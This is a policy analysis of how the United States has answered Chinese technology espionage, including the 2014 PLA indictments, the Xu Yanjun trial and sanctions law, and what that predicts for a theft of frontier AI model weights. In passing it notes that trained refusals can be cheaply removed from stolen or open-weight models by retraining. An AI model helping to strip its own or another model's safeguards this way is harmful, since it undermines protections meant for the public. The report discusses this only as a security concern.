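# How the United States has answered Chinese technology espionage, and what that predicts for stolen AI model weights

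## What could be stolen and how the United States can respond

Since 2014 the United States has answered Chinese theft of American technology with indictments, a diplomatic pledge, tariffs, export blacklists, sanctions and joint accusations with allies. The Chinese government has generally denied the thefts. Most cases involved industrial knowledge, such as engine designs and methods for making memory chips. American officials and legislators now also worry about theft of the weights of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. No state has been publicly confirmed to have stolen such weights, so a forecast of Washington's response has to rely on the older cases.

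In those cases American officials usually distinguished between two kinds of spying. Most states practise and tolerate traditional espionage, which seeks political or military knowledge. Washington objected to commercial cyber espionage, in which a state hacks to give its companies a competitive advantage. Stealing a frontier model could serve both purposes. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), Andrew Lohn told a congressional commission on China that leading models were starting to provide a tactical advantage in cybersecurity, and that stealing AI technology would also boost China's domestic industry. It is therefore unclear in advance which precedents would apply to a stolen model.

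### Weights, know-how and outputs

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. During training, computers adjust these numbers until the model's outputs come close to what its developers want. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND describes them as the parameters that encode an AI's core intelligence, and as the result of large investments in data, algorithms and computing power. Nearly all the expense of a model is in producing its weights, and a thief gets them without making any of those investments.

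Developers keep the size of their best models secret. For illustration, a model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer that in a little over two hours.

Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft, and there is no object for a court to seize or a government to hand back. Even if the thief promised to delete the file, no outsider could check that every copy was gone. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described a related problem with Chinese models that anyone may download. A government can find and replace telecoms equipment, but users can adapt a model, rename it and build it into products that do not disclose where it came from. The committee also wrote that anyone could strip the safeguards from one such model, made by the Chinese developer Zhipu,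 for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A stolen American model would have the same weakness, because its trained refusals to help with tasks such as hacking are part of the weights, and the thief can retrain the weights to remove them.

The thief still needs chips to hold the weights in fast memory and do arithmetic with them for every fragment of text the model produces. In the example above, just holding one copy would take thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Serving millions of customers or training a successor takes many thousands. China is short of advanced AI chips, though how short depends on what is counted. Mint's *Behind the Nvidia affair sits a vast Chinese spying machine* cites a United Nations report that gives the United States 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%, a ratio of five to one. 80,000 Hours' *China's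 AI runs on American chips* puts the American advantage in AI computing power at roughly sixteen to one. On either figure, China has enough chips to run a stolen model for a team of military hackers, but the shortage would make it harder for Beijing to offer the model to a whole economy.

Stealing weights should be distinguished from two other ways of acquiring a rival's AI. One is stealing designs, code or training methods, which shows the thief how to build a comparable model but still leaves them to pay for the training. The other is distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, which copies abilities without taking the weights. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation, reports that a smaller "student" model trained this way cannot reproduce the full capabilities of its powerful "teacher", and that the method does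 not remove the need for advanced computing power. Lohn told the commission that nobody is certain whether distillation breaks American law on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage. Distillation requires only access to a model's answers, but it fails when outsiders cannot query the model. As an example, Lohn said China would have to steal Mythos, which its developer Anthropic had withheld from general release, to learn what it can do.

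### The public record in late 2026

On 30 September 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked them to provide data on all known attempts by China or other hostile actors to illegally access their model weights, and to describe their defences. He warned that theft by China could erase the American lead in AI with one click. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the Reuters story by Alper that revealed the letters, reported that there were few known cases of malicious actors stealing weights, but that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported many cases of distillation.

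Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks had tried something similar in April, when they sent letters to nine firms. According to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026), they asked how many Chinese nationals had direct or indirect privileged access to weights, and requested answers by 20 May. The Office of Senator Banks (2026) said the senators also asked whether the companies could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models, and whether they had policies for reporting threats to the government. The letters suggest that Congress had no routine source for this information. Lohn's testimony, given the same week, proposed requiring AI companies to report breaches.

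One disclosure after Khanna's letters does involve weights. Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for other businesses, suffered two breaches in October. Its notice of 9 November said the first had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese trade report, describes the incomplete models as unfinished model weights. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the investigators blamed a well-known criminal group that hacks for money. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a state was involved or that a frontier developer's finished model was taken.

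Other breaches exposed know-how. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, another Reuters investigation, published in The Indian Express, reports that an outsider broke into OpenAI in 2023 and took details about its GPT-4 model. OpenAI said the intruder reached only messaging channels open to the whole company. In July 2026 researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI got into OpenAI's main code repository, which OpenAI says does not contain weights. In October federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, so China would not be the only suspect after a theft.

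The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no state has stolen model weights. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft may go unnoticed, and a company preparing to go public has reasons not to disclose one.

### The range of responses

The table lists responses roughly from mildest to most severe. The order is debatable in places, since blacklisting a large company can do far more harm than expelling a few diplomats.

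| Response | Legal authority | Who decides | Proof needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private protest | The President's constitutional power over diplomacy | White House, State Department or another department with a channel to Beijing | None in law |
| Public attribution | The same; no statute governs it | White House, with the intelligence agencies and the FBI | None in law; in practice, enough confidence to withstand a denial |
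| Indictment | Sections 1831 and 1832 of the federal criminal code; computer-fraud law | Justice Department and a grand jury | Probable cause to charge; proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict |
| Sanctions | Executive Order 13694; Protecting American Intellectual Property Act | Treasury Secretary under the order; President under the act | An official finding, which can rest on classified evidence |
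| Export blacklisting | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | A committee of departments that Commerce chairs | Reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that the party threatens US security or foreign policy |
| Tariffs | Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 | US Trade Representative, under the President's direction | A finding, after an investigation, against a foreign government's practices |
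| Expulsions | Vienna Conventions of 1961 and 1963 | President and State Department | None; the host country need not give reasons |
| Disruptive cyber operations | Military cyber statutes or the covert-action statute | President, or Defense Secretary under delegated authority | An executive judgement that no court reviews beforehand |
| Military force | The President's powers as commander in chief; Congress's war powers | President and Congress | No fixed standard at home; self-defence under the UN Charter requires an armed attack |

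Attribution means finding, and sometimes publicly stating, who carried out an intrusion. In joint attribution, several governments name the culprit together. A government can name a culprit without doing anything further, as Washington did in September 2026 when it accused DeepSeek and other Chinese labs of copying American models (The New Indian Express, *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals*, 2026). Every heavier measure depends on attribution, even if the government keeps its finding private.

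Prosecutors have two main charges, both from the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Section 1831, economic espionage, covers stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents, and carries up to 15 years in prison. Section 1832 covers ordinary commercial theft of trade secrets and carries up to 10 years. It requires proof that the thief meant to benefit someone other than the owner and knew or intended that the theft would hurt the owner. The tie to a foreign government is often hard to prove, but in January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI secrets on behalf of China. When the accused is in China, a charge seldom leads to a trial because the two countries have no extradition treaty.

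Both sections apply only to a trade secret, meaning information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Weights that a company keeps private should qualify easily. However, OpenAI employees told Reuters about years of lax controls, which a defence lawyer could cite to argue that the company did not take reasonable steps.

The United States can impose sanctions without a trial. Executive Order 13694, which President Obama issued in 2015, lets the Treasury freeze the property of foreigners behind serious malicious hacking. It also covers those who, for commercial advantage, receive or use trade secrets stolen by cyber means, according to the law firm Steptoe. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (PAIPA), in force since January 2023, applies however the secrets were stolen, so it would cover an employee who carried them out on a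 drive.

*U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets Stolen* (2026), a briefing by the law firm King & Spalding, sets out the legal test in PAIPA. The President must determine that a foreign person knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets, and that the theft is reasonably likely to cause, or has materially contributed to, a significant threat to national security, foreign policy, or the country's economic health or financial stability. For a company, he must choose at least five sanctions from a list of twelve, ranging from freezing property to banning American investment. Nobody used the act for three years. Its first targets, in February 2026, were a Russian broker of hacking tools called Operation Zero, its owner and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. Operation Zero had bought tools stolen by a manager at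 an American defence contractor. The State Department imposed five sanctions on the companies, the legal minimum. Steptoe notes that regulators have yet to show how broadly they read "significant threat", though it expects AI could qualify.

Companies need a licence to export controlled American goods and technology to foreign parties on the Commerce Department's Entity List. For a firm that needs advanced chips, being listed can matter more than a freeze on American bank accounts, which it may not have. Listing is also one of the twelve penalties available under PAIPA, but Commerce can list a firm under its own rules, which require less proof.

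Section 301 allows the United States to impose tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. It targets a government's conduct, so the Trade Representative has to investigate and show that a policy or practice burdens American commerce. A single theft of model weights would make a weak case, though the case would be stronger if the theft was part of a state programme. The tariffs would fall on importers and exporters who had nothing to do with the theft.

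Retaliation in kind means answering a cyber operation with a cyber operation against the state or company responsible. The armed forces can do this under the Defense Secretary's statutory authority. A 2018 law also allows them to disrupt an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" in cyberspace by any of four named countries, including China. Whether quiet copying counts as an attack is debatable. Military force is harder to justify. Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2012 that cyber activities causing death, injury or significant destruction would likely count as a use of force. Copying a file does not by itself cause any of these.

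Two ideas about deterrence recur in arguments over which of these measures to use. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty after the act, while deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed or to benefit whoever commits it. Most of the measures in the table are punishments. The Entity List can serve both purposes for model weights, since a thief without chips can do less with them. Better security at the AI companies would be the plainest form of denial, but it has to be in place before the theft.

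### What a past case can predict

Earlier cases can help predict the response to the next one in four ways, some more reliable than others. They show officials' habits, including which measures they use first and how long they take. Those habits are a fair guide when the stakes are similar, but the theft of a frontier model might raise the stakes considerably. Earlier cases also show the legal limits on a response. These limits apply whatever the stakes, at least until Congress changes the law, so they are the safest basis for predicting the first few months.

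Officials may also choose a milder response if they expect China to retaliate. In July 2020, the State Department ordered China to close its consulate in Houston, saying that this would protect American intellectual property. Within days, Beijing ordered the United States to close its consulate in Chengdu.

The effect of a response is the hardest thing to judge from a case, because it requires guessing what would have happened without the response. Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025. In 2026, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, a US government standards agency identified Zhipu's newest model as the most capable open-weight model in cyber operations. From this case alone, it is unclear whether the listing failed or whether Zhipu would have done even better with free access to American chips.

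All four readings depend on responses that became public. US law defines covert action as activity in which the American role is not meant to be apparent. If the United States has responded to Chinese thefts by breaking into the thieves' networks, the public record may not show it, and the visible responses will look milder and more legalistic than the full response. Even the mildest measures can go unreported for months. American officials raised the copying of AI models with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, and the first report of that exchange appeared in The Straits Times in November.

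## The 2014 indictment of PLA hackers

On 19 May 2014 the Justice Department published charges against five officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, for hacking American companies. A grand jury in western Pennsylvania, where five of the six victims were based, had approved the indictment in secret on 1 May. Attorney General Eric Holder called it the first case against a state actor for this type of hacking, according to the department's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*.

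All five men worked for Unit 61398, a signals-intelligence unit in Shanghai. The American security firm Mandiant had already published a report in February 2013 tracing a hacking group it called APT1 to the same unit. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", a long-running and usually state-backed hacking group.) Mandiant counted 141 victim organisations and reported that the group had taken 6.5 terabytes of data from one of them over ten months. That is more than six times the size of the one-terabyte model in the example above, so the size of a weights file would not have stopped these hackers more than a decade ago.

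### What the officers took

Prosecutors described the hackers' methods in an indictment filed in western Pennsylvania (U.S. District Court, 2014). An officer would send an employee an email that seemed to come from a colleague. Opening the attachment or link installed software that gave the hackers a way back in. They hid behind "hop points", which were hijacked computers in the United States, and used domain names to direct the traffic. At one provider, they usually switched their domains on at the start of the Shanghai working day and off at lunchtime, in the evening and at weekends. Wang Dong, Sun Kailiang and Wen Xinyu carried out the break-ins, while Huang Zhenyu and Gu Chunhui managed the domain accounts.

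Westinghouse, which designs nuclear power plants, agreed in 2007 to build four reactors in China for a state-owned company. The contracts transferred some technology but barred the Chinese partner from using it in competing plants abroad. In May 2010 Sun copied the specifications for the plants' pipes, pipe supports and pipe routing, which would have saved a competitor much of the cost of designing its own. The following winter, while the two companies were negotiating over more reactors, he took emails from senior managers, including the chief executive. Some were about whether the partner might become a rival. In total the hackers took at least 1.4 gigabytes from Westinghouse.

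SolarWorld, a German solar panel maker with American subsidiaries, was leading a trade case against Chinese manufacturers when Wen broke into its computers in May 2012. He and at least one other person returned at least twelve times by September. Prosecutors said a competitor could use the stolen cash-flow spreadsheets to tell how long SolarWorld could survive a fall in the market, and its cost data to tell how far to cut prices to hurt it. The production data would help a competitor copy SolarWorld's methods, and the emails with its lawyers revealed its position in the trade case.

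The commercial value of the other thefts is less obvious. Wang took the names and descriptions of more than 1,700 computers from U.S. Steel, and Wen took the passwords of at least 7,000 employees of Allegheny Technologies, a specialty metals maker. This information was mainly useful for further break-ins. Sun sent malicious emails to managers at the aluminium company Alcoa three weeks after it announced a partnership with a Chinese state-owned company. Unidentified hackers later took 2,907 Alcoa emails, some of them about that deal. The sixth victim was the United Steelworkers union, which campaigned against Chinese trade practices. Wen read its leaders' emails about trade strategy.

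Prosecutors did not trace any stolen file into a Chinese company's product or decision. They relied on what the stolen information would have made possible and when it was taken. Their most direct evidence linking the unit to Chinese industry was that a state-owned steel company had hired the unit, and that Huang had built the company a secret database about the steel industry, including American companies.

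The choice of charges was also cautious. Of the 31 counts, 29 concerned the hacking: conspiracy, unauthorised access, damage to computers and identity theft. Only the last two, economic espionage and theft of a trade secret, concerned the value of what the hackers took, and both rested on a single compressed file of Westinghouse pipe designs. Stolen model weights could support the same two charges. If prosecutors could not prove that the weights were a trade secret or that the thief meant to help a foreign government, they could still charge the break-in.

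The national-security blog emptywheel objected that much of the charged activity was spying on trade disputes, which the National Security Agency also does. The objection is reasonable for the union's emails and the break-in at U.S. Steel, but it doesn't apply to the reactor designs or SolarWorld's production data. The case therefore drew a less clear line between traditional and commercial espionage than officials suggested.

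### No arrests and more indictments

On the day the charges were announced, China summoned the American ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues (Tandon, 2014, *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China*). It suspended cooperation by withdrawing from a working group that the two governments had set up the year before. No country is known to have arrested any of the five officers.

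More cases followed. In *Persistent Enforcement*, Hinck and Maurer (2020) found 24 cases up to May 2019 in which American prosecutors blamed a foreign state for hacking or online influence operations, or in which Hinck and Maurer had reason to suspect a state's involvement. The cases included 195 counts against 93 people, 6% of whom had been arrested. Seven cases, listed below, concerned Chinese hackers, seven Iranians, six Russians, three Syrians and one a North Korean.

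| Filed | Accused | People | Counts | Alleged target | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | Officers of PLA Unit 61398 | 5 | 31 | Five companies and a union | None |
| June 2014 | Su Bin, who worked in aerospace | 1 | 4 | Data on American military aircraft | Su, in Canada |
| August 2017 | Yu Pingan | 1 | 1 | Three companies | Yu, in Los Angeles |
| September 2017 | Employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security company | 3 | 8 | Siemens, Moody's Analytics and Trimble | None |
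| October 2018 | Intelligence officers in Jiangsu province, with recruited hackers and insiders | 10 | Not given by Hinck and Maurer | Aircraft-engine technology | None |
| December 2018 | Two members of the hacking group APT10 | 2 | 3 | Companies that run other firms' computer systems | None |
| May 2019 | Wang Fujie and an unnamed man | 2 | 4 | Anthem, a health insurer | None |

The list depends partly on judgement. Prosecutors did not allege that China's government was responsible in the Boyusec and Anthem cases, but Hinck and Maurer included them because security researchers had linked the hackers to the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service. They also could not count charges that were still under seal. Even a complete list could describe how Washington used indictments but not what they achieved, because it would not measure how much hacking took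 place before and after each one.

The indictment does show how slow the process can be. Sun copied the pipe designs four years before the grand jury charged him. Prosecutors filed the Anthem case four and a half years after the theft, and the Jiangsu case more than three years after the last alleged intrusion. The Boyusec case was quicker, with charges four months after its latest activity. Reactor designs stay useful for decades, but newer models overtake a frontier model in less than four years, so an indictment at the usual pace would come after the thief had gotten most of the benefit.

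The Justice Department has kept bringing cases since Hinck and Maurer's list ended. In the main ones against alleged Chinese state hackers, it charged four people over the Equifax breach in February 2020, two in July 2020, five in September 2020, four in July 2021, seven in March 2024, one in December 2024, twelve in two cases in March 2025 and two in July 2025. Adding these to the table gives sixteen cases against about sixty people. These totals are minimums as of 2026, because they leave out smaller cases, sealed cases and any from the past year. Xu Zewei, whom Italian police detained in Milan in July 2025, is the only one of the newly accused known to have been arrested.

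The Equifax case is the most relevant to a theft of model weights because its motive was so mixed. In 2017, the credit-reporting agency lost the personal data of about 145 million Americans. Prosecutors charged four members of the PLA's 54th Research Institute, according to Just Security's *Disrupt, Don't Indict*. The hackers had sent their traffic through about 34 servers in nearly 20 countries and wiped log files daily, according to the Justice Department's announcement, quoted in *Evolutions in the U.S. Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* (Bund, 2020). Names, addresses and debts are obviously useful to an intelligence service looking for people to recruit, but prosecutors still charged economic espionage, arguing that the company's databases were trade secrets.

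Washington had brought no charges over a similar theft in 2015, when hackers, probably from Chinese intelligence, took the records of 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's personnel agency. Hinck and Maurer suggest that this was because officials saw the theft as traditional espionage. One difference is that Equifax is a private company with property to protect. So are AI companies, so prosecutors could probably charge the theft of a model even if the PLA wanted it purely for military use.

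### Whether the charges deter anyone

In December 2018, days after the APT10 charges, the law scholars Goldsmith and Williams published the best-known attack on the policy. *The Failure of the United States’ Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* (2018) called it "a magnificent failure", at least on the public record and by its own stated aims. They argued first that an indictment exposes a few officers and stops them from travelling, while the hacking brings China billions of dollars in commercial benefits and a huge store of information about Americans. They saw no reason why the harm from indictments should outweigh these gains for China's leaders.

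China promised in September 2015 to stop commercial cyber espionage, and reports of such hacking then fell. In 2018 this was the obvious evidence that the first indictment had worked, but Goldsmith and Williams thought it more likely that Chinese hackers had learned to hide better and that Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign had curbed officers who stole on their own account. They also argued that indictments could do harm, because announcing a huge theft and then punishing nobody shows other countries that America is easy to steal from. China may also learn from the published evidence how American intelligence watches its hackers.

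Defenders mostly answer that deterrence is the wrong test. John Carlin, who ran the Justice Department's national security division when it brought the 2014 case, said that "criminal action alone" would not solve the problem and "was never the strategy" (FCW's *DOJ official says 'name and shame' is one piece of the puzzle* (2019)). On this view, charges put facts on the record, help prepare for sanctions, discourage hackers from traveling abroad and define a norm against commercial theft. Bund adds that a government that stops charging hackers may seem to accept what they do. Goldsmith and Williams have the opposite worry, that bringing charges makes the government look weak. The public evidence does not settle which impression matters more in Beijing.

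The two sides disagree less about deterrence than they seem to. Hinck and Maurer, who favour steady use of charges, concluded that the charges did not seem to hurt foreign governments enough to make them stop. Friedman (2026), in *The US Playbook for Digital Warfare*, defends sanctions and prosecutions as core instruments of American power but concedes that they do not necessarily halt hostile operations. The other benefits of charges are more modest and easier to check.

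The 2014 indictment is unusually detailed. It names individual malicious files, and officials published photographs of all five men. But no defence lawyer has tested the allegations. The day after the announcement, Goldsmith wrote that proving the charges at trial would be very hard without revealing a good deal about American spying on China. Such detail can still persuade other governments. When the APT10 charges came out, twelve American allies issued statements condemning China's behaviour.

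The link between indictments and sanctions was weak for years. By the end of 2018 the Treasury had used its cyber sanctions against Russians, Iranians and North Koreans, but never against China for commercial hacking. The Trump administration considered sanctions alongside the APT10 charges, but Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin blocked them for fear of upsetting trade talks, according to press reports that Goldsmith and Williams cite. In March 2024, however, the Treasury sanctioned a Wuhan company and two of the seven men whom prosecutors charged the same day. Sanctions do not require an indictment, so the charges only make them easier to defend in public.

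Travel restrictions have worked only against people who left China. Of the 24 people in the table, the police caught two, Su Bin and Yu Pingan, and neither was a serving officer. In both cases prosecutors had filed charges at most a few days before the arrest and had not announced them. Xu Zewei's indictment was also under seal until his arrest. Arrests therefore seem to depend on keeping charges secret, because announcing them mostly warns suspects to stay at home. Prosecutors have to choose between secrecy and publicity, and a government that wants to be seen responding to the theft of a frontier model would be under pressure to announce the charges.

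There is some evidence that exposure disrupts hacking groups. Bund cites the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that APT1, APT3 and APT10 stopped operating, at least in their original form, after accusations that detailed their work. Boyusec, which researchers linked to APT3, disbanded within about a month of the charges against its employees becoming public. But private researchers had exposed APT1 and APT3 before prosecutors did. The 2014 indictment records that on 20 February 2013, within days of Mandiant's report, a member of the conspiracy changed the registration details of several of the group's domains. Another member set up a new domain in April 2014. Publicity evidently made the group change its tools, but it was still at work fourteen months later. A reorganisation of the PLA in 2016 also moved much of the hacking to the MSS, which would have broken up some groups anyway.

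China accepted the norm in words in 2015, and the G20 group of large economies endorsed it. The indictment probably helped, as one part of a campaign of pressure. However, The Cipher Brief's *Cyber Indictments* credits the threat of sanctions for China's arrest of several hackers on an American list just before Xi's visit to Washington that September. John Demers, Carlin's successor at the Justice Department, argued in 2019 that the norm must exist because 90% of the economic espionage cases the department had charged in eight years involved China, so the rest of the world was not doing it. This argument is weak, since the department chooses which cases to pursue, and it offers little reassurance about China, the country the policy was meant to change.

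Hinck and Maurer raise the possibility, which neither camp emphasizes, that charges could encourage more theft. In a well-known experiment, Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late, and more parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for. Chinese officials might similarly come to treat a few unenforceable charges as an acceptable consequence of a valuable theft, though nobody has shown that they do.

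An indictment documents the government's evidence and the offence that prosecutors chose to charge well, but it is a poor guide to how much theft is going on, because officials also choose when to publish. Sixteen of Hinck and Maurer's 24 cases became public under President Trump, but investigators had begun many of them under President Obama, and the Trump administration started unsealing charges that its predecessor had held back. The burst of indictments in 2018 partly reflected that decision.

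## The conviction of Xu Yanjun and the record of the China Initiative

Unlike the PLA officers charged in 2014, the intelligence officer Xu Yanjun stood trial in the United States. He joined the MSS in 2003 and became a deputy division director in Jiangsu province, responsible for obtaining foreign aviation technology, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Yanjun Xu* (2024). From 2013 he and his colleagues invited engineers from companies such as Honeywell, Boeing and the French firm Safran to give paid talks in China. Local experts told Xu beforehand what they wanted to learn, met the visitors, and afterwards assessed the value of the information. Xu mostly approached people with ties to China and posed as Qu Hui, an official of a provincial science association.

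### How the FBI caught him

GE Aviation, based near Cincinnati, makes the front fan of some of its jet engines from composite material, which is lighter than metal. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, no other company had managed to duplicate the fan. In March 2017 a man from a Nanjing aeronautics university contacted David Zheng, a GE engineer who specialised in the fan's blades, on LinkedIn and invited him to speak. Zheng replied that he could not share GE's proprietary information, but he copied five of the company's training documents to his own laptop before he flew out, and did not tell GE about the talk.

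Zheng met Xu in Nanjing and received $3,500. It is unclear whether he disclosed any secrets. He later told the FBI that the talk contained none, the Cincinnati television station WCPO reported in *How the Cincinnati FBI cracked the Chinese spy case at GE Aviation*. But he also said that when the projector failed, a university employee plugged a USB drive into the laptop, which held all five documents. Xu later told Zheng that the earlier files contained "pretty good stuff".

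On 1 November 2017 FBI agents searched Zheng's home. Bradley Hull, one of the two lead agents, described what followed in SpyCast's *Tricked and Extradited* (2026). Zheng admitted wrongdoing only after an interview of nearly eight hours. The agents told him that prosecutors would not charge him if he helped catch the people who had recruited him and gave up working in aviation for good.

From then on the FBI wrote Zheng's side of the conversation. Hull's team gave him a branching script in English and Mandarin so he could answer messages at night without an agent beside him. The agents had him offer to return to Nanjing at Chinese New Year, when they knew the university would be empty, and his contact there passed him to Xu. They had read Xu's private diary and knew he disliked his boss, so they had Zheng complain about a difficult boss of his own. GE's experts approved every document and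 message before Zheng sent it.

Xu's requests became more specific, and he asked for system specifications, the design process and the "containment analysis" for the fan's casing, which has to hold a blade that breaks off in flight. He sent Zheng instructions for listing every file on Zheng's work laptop, then asked him to copy files to a portable drive and bring the laptop to Europe. According to Hull, the MSS planned to collect the laptop in Amsterdam, keep it for a week and return it in Paris.

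The FBI wanted the meeting in Belgium, which has an economic espionage law very similar to the American one. That makes extradition easier, because a judge can see that the conduct is a crime in both countries. Zheng therefore told Xu that his boss was making the whole team attend an Easter brunch in Brussels. Xu was furious and said he had permission to visit the Netherlands and France but not Belgium. He went anyway. FBI staff from the American embassy held the brunch in case the MSS was watching, and one of them played the boss.

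On Easter Sunday, 1 April 2018, a surveillance team spotted Xu in central Brussels but lost him in the crowd. He later returned to photograph the café where he was to meet Zheng. Four plainclothes Belgian officers arrested Xu and an MSS colleague and carried them about 300 yards to police cars. Xu had $7,000 in envelopes, blank memory cards, a card reader and an empty hard drive. The two men had four phones, and someone remotely wiped one shortly after the arrest.

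### The trial and the price of a fan blade

Belgium extradited Xu in October 2018. The pandemic and the volume of evidence in Mandarin delayed the trial, and a Cincinnati jury convicted him on all four counts in November 2021. The counts were conspiracy and attempt, each charged both as economic espionage and as theft of trade secrets, so prosecutors did not have to prove that GE had lost anything. American appeals courts have also held that an attempt charge does not require a genuine trade secret, as long as the defendant believed he was getting one. Agents could set a similar trap for someone seeking model weights, using a file of worthless numbers as bait.

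Much of the evidence came from Xu's own iCloud account, where he had backed up his iPhone for years. Hull recalls that a search warrant for the account produced more than five terabytes of data. The files included a personnel form describing Xu's MSS career and a diary of his meetings with sources, his payments to them and his affairs. Because the FBI had obtained the key files with ordinary warrants, the trial largely avoided the exposure of American spying that Goldsmith had feared in 2014. The bureau still refuses to discuss how it first noticed Xu.

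The sentence depended partly on what the fan technology was worth, and estimates varied widely. GE told Hull that losing the laptop would have cost it about $1.42 billion in working hours, testing and information. Probation officials started from the cost of developing an engine and put the intended loss at between $65 million and $150 million. The judge assumed that a Chinese competitor would take 1% of GE's commercial engine business for one year, which gave a loss of $50,094,000, and he sentenced Xu to 20 years in prison. A court sentencing someone for stealing model weights would have a similar choice between what the developer spent on training and what it might lose in sales. Lost sales would be much harder to estimate than training costs for a model that becomes outdated within a year or two.

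On appeal, Xu argued that the conspiracy counts combined separate schemes, that a former CIA officer had improperly testified about his intentions, and that the sentence was unreasonable. The appeals court rejected all three arguments in the summer of 2024. It accepted that company insiders had received shorter sentences for similar crimes, but held that they were not comparable to an international spy who had pursued several companies over five years. Another GE engineer, Xiaoqing Zheng, was sentenced to two years for conspiring to commit economic espionage with turbine technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-GE Engineer’s Economic Espionage Conviction Withstands Appeal* (2024).

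### The prisoner exchange

Xu served about a third of his sentence. In November 2024 President Biden commuted it to time served, on condition that Xu leave the United States and not return (U.S. Department of Justice, *Executive Grant of Clemency*, 2024). The only reason given was "the national interest". The White House acknowledged that the clemency was part of an exchange for three Americans held in China (Washington Examiner, *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange deal*). Beijing announced that four people had returned and said the United States had held at least three of them for "political purposes", but it named none of them (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2024). Together, the American documents and the Chinese announcement leave little doubt that Xu returned to China.

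Biden also released Ji Chaoqun, a source of Xu's who had joined the US Army, and Jin Shanlin. FactCheck.org noted in *Posts Wrongly Conflate U.S.-China Prisoner Swap with Biden’s Recent Pardons* (2024) that Jin had been in prison for child pornography. Beijing's description was therefore a poor fit in at least his case.

Hull said the sentence was meant to send a message to the MSS and to deter people in Western companies who might help it. The exchange probably weakened the message to the MSS more than the deterrent to company insiders. An MSS officer can now hope that Beijing will bargain for him, although more than six years in prison is still a serious risk. An engineer who has settled in Ohio with a family has less to gain from being sent to China, and he cannot count on Beijing to ask for him.

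The exchange could also give China a reason to detain more Americans, because it showed that China can trade prisoners it already holds for an intelligence officer. China does not appear to have detained the three Americans in this exchange to recover Xu. It had held Mark Swidan since 2012 and Kai Li since 2016, both before Xu's arrest in Brussels, and John Leung since 2021, according to the U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *November 24-30*.

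Some of the damage to the MSS was permanent. The FBI kept Xu's files, which contained more than 2,000 contacts, ranging from sources to people he simply knew. The investigation led to further prosecutions, including Ji's. It is not known whether the MSS recruits fewer engineers as a result. A year after the exchange, Tromblay (2025), in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, still rated insiders as the most damaging route for Chinese economic espionage. Any deterrent effect was too small to change his ranking.

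### Why the case has not been repeated

Hull was asked in June 2026 whether any other Chinese spies had been extradited to the United States, and said that to his knowledge the case "remains unique". A lack of investigations does not explain this, since the FBI's director said in January 2022 that more than 2,000 of its investigations concerned Chinese attempts to steal information and technology (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025).

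GE's cooperation was unusual. Hull said that when the FBI warns companies about an employee, many ask for the name, fire the person and consider the matter closed. GE instead let the correspondence run for months and supplied material for it. An AI company would have to do the same with someone it suspected of wanting its model weights, its most valuable file.

The FBI also needed a country willing to make the arrest. Ben Glassman, then the federal prosecutor in Cincinnati, told WCPO that the most likely places were 11 European countries with an FBI office and favourable extradition practices. Belgium wanted to see the evidence first. Canada arrested Su Bin and Italy arrested Xu Zewei in similar cases, but neither man was a serving intelligence officer. MSS officers can avoid most of the risk by meeting their sources in China, as Xu Yanjun usually did, and the publicity from his trial gave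 them a good reason to do so.

The lure would be the hardest part to repeat after a theft of model weights. Knowledge of how to make a fan blade is scattered across documents, test results and people's heads, so Xu had to keep coming back to Zheng. A thief who has copied a model's weights may never need to contact the source again. An operation like the one in Brussels could catch someone who was still trying to get the weights, but it would be much less useful after the weights had been copied.

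### What the China Initiative prosecuted

On 1 November 2018, three weeks after Xu's first appearance in Cincinnati, the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, led by John Demers, to counter economic espionage, trade-secret theft and hacking. According to a department fact sheet, it also aimed to find bribery cases against Chinese companies that competed with American ones. The engineering-education magazine ASEE Prism (2022) reported that the department told all 93 US attorneys and the FBI's 56 field offices to look for cases.

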